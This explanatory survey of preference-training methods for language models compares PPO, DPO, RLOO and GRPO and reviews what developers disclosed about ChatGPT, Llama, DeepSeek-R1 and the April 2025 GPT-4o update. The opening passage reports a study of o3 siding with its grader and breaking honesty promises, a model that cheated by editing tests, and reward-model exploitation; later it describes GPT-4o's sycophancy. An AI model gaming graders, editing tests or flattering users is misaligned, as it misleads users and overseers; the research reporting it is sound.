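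They applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed much less when those other parties were in conflict with each other.

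The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model must promise not to use a tool it needs for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before learning from the documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

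To check the method, the researchers tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained it on coding tasks. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15. The method was less reliable for a model deliberately trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

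The evidence that a model becomes more responsive to graders during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" to include reward models, evaluation graders and monitoring systems, and the invented documents described an automatic program that scores code. The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever scores it, but doesn't show how much of this effect, if any, comes from rewards learned from human comparisons.

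## Comparisons of PPO with simpler methods

Training a language model with PPO requires keeping four networks in memory, generating new responses for every batch, and tuning many settings. Three popular methods avoid some of this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keep the reinforcement learning but replace the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

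Comparisons of these methods use two kinds of training signal: preferences, from people or from an AI system standing in for them, and automatic checks of the answer, such as running code against tests. Lambert treats training on each as a separate stage, with preferences mostly shaping a model's style and checkable answers improving its performance on tasks such as mathematics. A method that works well with one signal may not work well with the other.

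### Training directly on comparisons

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and applying the usual cross-entropy loss gives

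$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $h$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a response. This is the reward model's loss with $\beta h$ as the score, so the language model doubles as its own reward model. Training only needs the probabilities that two networks give to responses already in the dataset. It never has to write a response.

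In the example of two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula recovers the correct difference in reward. With equal starting chances and $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy gave the responses probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. Their implied rewards are 0.5 × log(0.881/0.5) = 0.28 and 0.5 × log(0.119/0.5) = −0.72. Neither matches the true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, and comparisons can determine only that difference.

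As in training a reward model, the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" first compared DPO with PPO on writing positive film reviews, using GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward can't explain PPO's poorer result.

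For the next test, the researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Stiennon's dataset of human comparisons between Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements, with a margin of error of about six points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

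The evidence on dialogue is weaker. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained with PPO, but couldn't find a prompt or setting that made it beat an ordinary pretrained model. So they used the best of 128 responses as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO's loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If both start at 10% and training lowers the chosen response to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls, even though the model now writes the chosen response half as often. The 14 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to responses that nobody compared.

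Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any policy PPO can reach by fully maximising a best-fitting reward model also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't be reached by PPO in this way. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two responses equal probability and a third zero probability, and the data contains a single comparison between the first two. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% minimises DPO's loss, but PPO's KL penalty would rule it out. Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so the problem is milder in practice. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 11% to 23%. PPO's reward model also scored such responses too highly, but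 PPO limited the effect of this error by sampling its own responses and applying the KL penalty to them.

Xu and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on a set of expert comparisons about safety. A separate evaluation model rated 99.5% of PPO's responses safe, but only 55% of DPO's. Most of DPO's problem came from the data, whose responses were unlike those the model would write:

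- Training the model to imitate the dataset's safe responses first raised DPO's figure to 72%.
- Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 81%.
- Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 96% but made the responses less helpful.
- Having the model write new responses, which a reward model then compared, raised it to 99.9% over several rounds.

The last method, iterative DPO, needs both a reward model and sampling, so it loses most of DPO's computational advantage. Its responses were also less helpful than PPO's.

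On Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 rated PPO's replies better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The differences were larger on programming tasks, where tests check the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by versions of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The models had five attempts at each problem on APPS, while on CodeContest they wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten.

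| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

DPO scored zero because its model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so the score is weak evidence of how DPO would perform when training works. But iterative DPO also made the supervised model worse, even though the tests labelled its programs almost perfectly. PPO's gain depended on the model's size. With 7 billion parameters, the PPO model scored slightly below the supervised model.

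### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each dataset. They averaged the models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

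| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more. Models trained with DPO had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on which of 14 datasets was used.

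PPO's largest average gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It did better on coding with all five datasets. The safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training on volunteers' votes made the DPO model much less safe and the PPO model somewhat less safe. Averaged over the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly worse on safety.

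PPO can also train on prompts that have no comparisons, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. DPO cannot use such prompts directly. When Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO on prompts from a set of school mathematics problems, using reward models with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to as much as 62%.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

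*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) kept reinforcement learning but questioned whether language models need PPO's version of it. PPO's critic and clipping are meant to control noisy gradients and destructive updates. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that these risks are smaller for a language model than for a robot whose policy starts out random, because the language model starts out competent and gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step. They also suggested treating the whole response as a single action, as in Williams's original REINFORCE, since the reward model scores only the finished response.

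REINFORCE works better with a baseline, and a critic is only one way to get one. RLOO samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the *other* responses as the baseline for each:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first has a baseline of 0, the average of the other three rewards, and an advantage of 1. Each of the others has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the average gradient stays correct.

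RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier example of a summary that replaced Leeds with London, a good critic could have attributed the low reward to the word "London". RLOO would lower the probability of the entire summary and rely on other samples to show which parts were good.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two datasets of human preferences. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with human-written summaries or with the preferred replies in the dialogue data.

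| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

In the main reported result, the token-level policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, although the figures in the table give a range of 2.8 to 20.3. This method still uses a learned baseline, but it counts the full return and omits PPO's clipping.

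Other experiments in the paper help to explain the gap. PPO clipped its loss less than 5% of the time, and removing clipping either slightly improved the reward or had no effect. The parameter $\lambda$ mattered more. PPO earned the most reward with $\lambda$ at 1, which relies least on the critic's predictions, and earned less as $\lambda$ fell. On simulated robots, values slightly below 1 had usually worked best. With $\lambda$ at 1 and no clipping or probability ratio, PPO becomes the token-level policy gradient, so much of the gap may come from the choice of $\lambda$, which users can change.

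### Group relative policy optimisation

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. Like RLOO, it samples a group of responses to each prompt and has no critic. Unlike RLOO, it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

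For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO applies each response's advantage to all its tokens and uses it in PPO's clipped objective, with a separate probability ratio for each token. This lets GRPO take several steps on a batch, which plain REINFORCE can't safely do.

Subtracting the group's mean instead of the leave-one-out average makes little difference, since it only multiplies every advantage by the same factor (0.75 in a group of four). Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 16, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 if eight answers are correct, and 3.87 if it is the only correct one. The RLOO advantages are 0.53 and 1, so GRPO gives more weight than RLOO does to prompts that the model nearly always fails or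 nearly always solves.

GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token in the longer answer is penalised a tenth as much. This can teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. Liu and colleagues pointed out both effects in 2025 and removed the two divisions in a version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". They found that it stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer without reducing accuracy. Without the two divisions, the advantage is the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

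### Why the comparisons disagree

The main comparisons, in terms of their training signal and result, are as follows.

| Study | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Human preferences (summaries) | DPO ahead of PPO |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Human preferences | REINFORCE and RLOO ahead of PPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Human preferences | PPO ahead of DPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Checkable answers (code) | PPO far ahead of DPO |
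| Ivison and colleagues | Preferences of people and AI | PPO slightly ahead of DPO |

Two of the studies contradict each other. Ahmadian and Xu each trained Llama models with about 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and used GPT-4 as a judge. In Ahmadian's experiment, DPO beat the reference replies 62% of the time, while PPO beat them 32% of the time. In Xu's experiment, PPO beat DPO.

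The most likely explanation is that PPO went wrong in Ahmadian's experiment. The PPO model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 104 for DPO. Few questions have a good answer that short, and GPT-type judges have tended to favour longer text in other experiments. The gap of 20 points or more on this task is therefore weak evidence against PPO itself. The difference of about three points on summaries is more believable, but that PPO run may also have been weak. In the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summariser, a Pythia model of the same size trained with PPO beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, though the judge was GPT-3.5.

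Tuning can easily produce differences this large. With a batch size of 64, Xu's first version of PPO solved only 18% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the supervised model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38%, larger batches to 42%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44%. Stopping at the first version would have made PPO look harmful. On dialogue, the same changes raised the average score from a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718 (the supervised model scored 0.532), so careful tuning seems to matter more for hard problems. The paper's main text reports no similar search over DPO's settings, so the comparison may have favoured PPO.

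PPO's results also depend on its reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but the average across all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The small average gain was surprising because the larger model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses. In the programming experiments, the tests gave PPO an almost perfect reward signal, which may be one reason its lead was largest there.

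DPO depends more than PPO does on whether the comparisons cover responses that the model would actually write. Rafailov's summaries came from a model similar to the one being trained, which favoured DPO. Xu's safety data came from elsewhere, and DPO improved greatly once the researchers reduced the mismatch between the data and the model's own responses.

### Fresh responses or a fixed dataset

PPO, RLOO and GRPO learn from responses that the current policy has just written (online data), while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set (offline data). To test how much this matters, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, held the loss constant and changed only the source of the responses. They used a relative of DPO called IPO, with the loss

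$$\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - m\big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO's loss. Training moves the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed margin $m$, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. In the offline version, the pairs came from the original dataset. In the online version, the policy generated both responses and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose between them. A larger preference model replaced the human judge, as in Gao's experiments with simulated judges.

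On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence and always reached a higher peak, even though the researchers tuned settings only for the offline version. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat.

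Neither the greater variety nor the higher quality of online responses could explain the gap between online and offline training on its own. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at predicting which of two responses people would prefer, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve with data from a model close to the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training.

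The advantage of online training is puzzling in theory. A reward model learns about human preferences only from the comparisons, so its scores for new responses can't add information that the comparisons lacked. If the policy and the reward model can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum, fitting a reward model and then maximising it produces the same policy as DPO.

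Swamy and colleagues proposed an explanation for online training's advantage over DPO in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). For many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than writing one, so a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies, while DPO has to find a good policy directly. The theory predicts that online training should lose its advantage when writing a response is as easy as judging one, and this happened in an experiment with two-word summaries.

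One objection is that the reward model and the policy are often the same size and start from the same network, so a reward model that is simpler in principle may not be easier to learn. Another explanation of the same results is coverage. DPO matches the two-stage method only if the comparisons cover the responses the policy might write, and sampling from the policy shows which responses they miss. Tang's results fit parts of both accounts. DPO-like training can produce a model that judges responses well but writes poorly, as one would expect from Swamy's theory, but offline data from a model similar to the policy helps, as the coverage account predicts. Neither account supports PPO in particular, since Tang's online method did not use it.

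### Changing or removing clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping almost irrelevant, but it has become a main concern in training on checkable answers. This is largely because systems differ in how many steps they take on each batch, and clipping matters only when they take many. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and varied the number of passes over each batch. Even with clipping, GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and in most cases collapsed completely by 16.

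Researchers replaced clipping with the quadratic penalty from Simple Policy Optimization, which pulls a ratio back after it has passed the limit. On tasks with checkable answers, the new method learned more slowly at first and reached about the same accuracy as GRPO, but training stayed stable with more passes over the data.

Removing clipping also helped in a test with a learned reward. The researchers started from a supervised Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it using RLOO with and without clipping. GPT-4.1 preferred the two models' answers about equally often, but after a correction for length, the model trained without clipping scored 11.3% and the clipped version 7.3%. The model trained without clipping also kept more of its ability to follow precise instructions, scoring 56% on a test where the clipped version scored 47% and the original model 60%. Its performance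 on general tests fell by 4–5%, compared with 12–16% for the clipped version. These results suggest that clipping can affect what a model learns from preferences even when the uncorrected win rate hardly changes.

Other researchers have kept clipping but changed the limits. DAPO, published by Yu and colleagues in 2025, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Because the limits apply to the ratio of new to old probability, a rare but useful reasoning step is otherwise slow to become common. DAPO also discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in such a group is zero. With these and other changes, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding those prompts rather than from raising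 the limit.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, clips whole responses instead of tokens. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If one token in a 100-token response becomes twice as likely and the rest stay the same, GRPO can clip that token, but GSPO's ratio for the response is only 1.007. Using one ratio for the whole response suits a reward given for the whole response, and it makes GSPO less sensitive to noise in single tokens.

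Such noise can make training fail. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO using 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones but less precise. After about 100 steps, the models began to write garbled text. Rounding caused only small errors in the probabilities, but the errors in their ratios were 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. Many ratios therefore wrongly appeared to be below the clipping limit of 0.8, so clipping removed the gradient that should have made the garbled tokens less likely. Lowering the limit to 0.6 prevented the breakdown but also reduced the reward. Regularly adjusting both the upper and lower limits to match a 16-bit calculation restored normal performance.

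### Bringing back the critic

Dropping the critic saves memory, but the model has to write several responses to every prompt. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, got results from PPO with a critic that were competitive with GRPO's while writing only one response per prompt. They changed the clipping to limit the product of the ratio and the advantage, which determines the size of each token's update:

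$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\, -\alpha,\, \alpha)$$

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, this improved PPO's best accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 points and GRPO's by 0.6 to 1.5 points across four Qwen models. But the formula lacks one of PPO's safeguards. If a bad action with an advantage of −1 becomes 50% more likely and $\alpha$ is 1.2, its gradient is zero, whereas PPO would push its probability back down.

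A critic should be most useful for long chains of reasoning, where one score may cover thousands of tokens and only a few of them contain the mistake. But PPO's standard settings also work worst on long responses. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward reaches early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions, and a critic copied from the reward model initially predicts badly from unfinished text.

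VAPO, which Yue and colleagues published in 2025, deals with both problems. It trains the critic on the starting policy's responses before changing the policy, computes the critic's targets with $\lambda$ at 1, and uses a higher $\lambda$ for longer responses when it updates the policy. It also uses DAPO's higher upper limit for clipping. The same Qwen model used for DAPO scored 60% on the 2024 AIME when trained with VAPO, compared with 5% when trained with ordinary PPO. Without the critic's preliminary training, the VAPO score fell to 11%.

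## What developers disclose about released models

What developers publish about their released models is the evidence for which methods companies use in their products, since controlled comparisons show only which method won in an experiment. These accounts list the components of a model's training but seldom show which one made the difference, because a company rarely releases a second version trained without one of them. Some accounts have also become vaguer. OpenAI named the algorithm behind ChatGPT in 2022, whereas the largest American laboratories now publish little about their optimisers.

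### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) wrote that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogues. To get comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fitted reward models to the rankings, trained the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

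OpenAI also traced some of ChatGPT's faults to this training. It blamed the chatbot's wordiness on over-optimisation and on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. False answers were hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Human demonstrations could also cause errors, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than on what the trainer knows. For example, a trainer who knows an obscure date will write it down, which may teach a model that hasn't learned the date to make one up.

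The announcement doesn't give the number of comparisons, the PPO settings or any test of the chatbot trained without PPO. It shows that PPO was used to train the most famous product of this research, but not how much PPO contributed.

### Llama 2

Meta was much more open about Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. That month, in Interconnects' *Llama 2*, Lambert called the release a big step at a time when research sharing was "at an all-time low".

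According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report, the company collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon's team had used for summaries. It also had 1.5 million from public datasets. Raters marked how much better the chosen answer was on a four-point scale, and the reward model's loss used this through a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

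The margin is large when the rater saw a clear difference and small when the answers were close. If the chosen answer already scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and its gradient on each score has size 0.27. An illustrative margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69 and the gradient to 0.5, so training pushes harder to widen the gap.

Even with so much data, the helpfulness reward model predicted only 63% of held-out choices about helpfulness. It was right on 81% of the pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" and 55% of those marked negligibly better or unsure. Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on the clear cases matters most.

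Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict, which might make it hard for one model to learn both. PPO used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low.

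Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model and, up to the fourth, used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta then trained both the largest model and the smaller ones to imitate the selected answers. Unlike PPO, rejection sampling chooses among many answers to each prompt and keeps the model that writes them fixed for the whole round. The researchers noted that repeated rounds make the difference between the two methods less pronounced.

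Rejection sampling also caused a setback. The third version learned only from samples generated by the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

After the fourth version, Meta ran PPO on top of rejection sampling, a simpler method. The settings resembled InstructGPT's, with batches of 512 responses and eight gradient steps per batch. For the largest model, training took 200 to 400 rounds of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours in total. *Llama 2* describes PPO as standard in the RLHF literature, though Meta added it late in its own project.

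### Direct preference optimisation in open models

Smaller groups often trained models without preference data. Lambert recalls a period after ChatGPT's release when many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Early open chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to imitate a limited amount of human data and a lot of synthetic text. The doubt lasted partly because groups working in the open couldn't afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data. Lambert thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early gained an advantage.

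Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced the computing needed for training, but it still required people or models to supply comparisons. Meta switched to it for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing than PPO for large models and performed better. Ivison and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead with a 13-billion-parameter model, but the lead was so small that developers could reasonably choose between the methods based on computing requirements.

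Meta tried to keep the comparisons close to what its current models would write, which matters more for DPO than for PPO. For the version of Llama 3 that handles images, people compared outputs from a pool of the best recent models, rated them on a seven-point scale, and could correct mistakes in the answer they chose. When the researchers picked the best of several samples for the model to imitate, they reused the others as rejected answers. They could also have a language model insert errors into good answers to make artificial pairs.

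### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that relied much less on human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with GRPO directly after pretraining, without any demonstrations. A program rewarded the model for giving the correct final answer to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

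DeepSeek's researchers didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. They also loosened both of the usual limits on the policy. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, they set the clip range $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so the limits on the probability ratio were −9 and 11. A ratio can't be negative, so clipping never stopped a bad token from becoming rarer, and a good token's gradient vanished only once the token had become 11 times as likely. They found that lower values of $\epsilon$ cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. They also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the policy near its starting point over the whole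 run.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at tasks like writing. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations at the start, a further round of imitation in the middle, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that included preferences.

DeepSeek's earlier model V3, rather than people, judged the response pairs used to train the reward model for helpfulness. It compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the researchers averaged the results. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. The researchers trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score was based only on the final summary shown to the user, while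 the safety score also covered the reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives test scores after each stage of training, which is unusual for a developer's report. Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measure how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's responses.

| Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the first examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
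| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Imitating a wider set of answers | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with preferences added | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Checkable rewards mainly improved the model's mathematics, while the last stage mainly improved how often judges preferred its answers. This supports Lambert's view that the two signals serve different purposes. But the last stage also introduced new kinds of prompts, so the preference rewards may not account for all of the improvement. V3 had also judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the gain on that test may partly come from the model learning to write answers that this kind of judge prefers.

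The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. The researchers found that more steps with these rewards could lead the policy to exploit the reward model, the same over-optimisation that Stiennon's team had seen in 2020. They still had people write example answers for tasks that no program can check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become obsequious, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

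In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised this post as "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account that followed to a good engineering report on a service failure.

That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

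A small shift in the weights given to reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher (the numbers are invented). If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training will favour it.

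Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

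The failed user test was circular. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, and then tested it by asking users the same thing. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of test in 2019.

The incident is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The signal also came from users who chose to rate single answers, not from trained raters comparing pairs of answers. We can therefore infer little from it about carefully collected comparisons, and nothing about PPO in particular, because OpenAI didn't name the algorithm.

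### Training recipes in late 2026

In 2025, OpenAI described its general method as imitation of ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". These signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI gave much less detail in this description than in the ChatGPT announcement, and did not specify whether it still used PPO or how much of the reward came from human comparisons.

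*WildTrace*, an October 2026 paper on detecting training data, describes the field's typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and calls GRPO widely used. Cui and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 models used GSPO, the variant that clips whole responses. Both descriptions come from outsiders, so they are better evidence of what is common than of what any one company does today.

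| Model | Date | Source of reward | Optimiser | Human comparisons in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Reward models | PPO | Yes |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Two reward models | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Yes, 1.4 million |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Comparisons used directly | DPO | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Automatic checks | GRPO | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Automatic checks and reward models | GRPO | No, an AI system judged the pairs |
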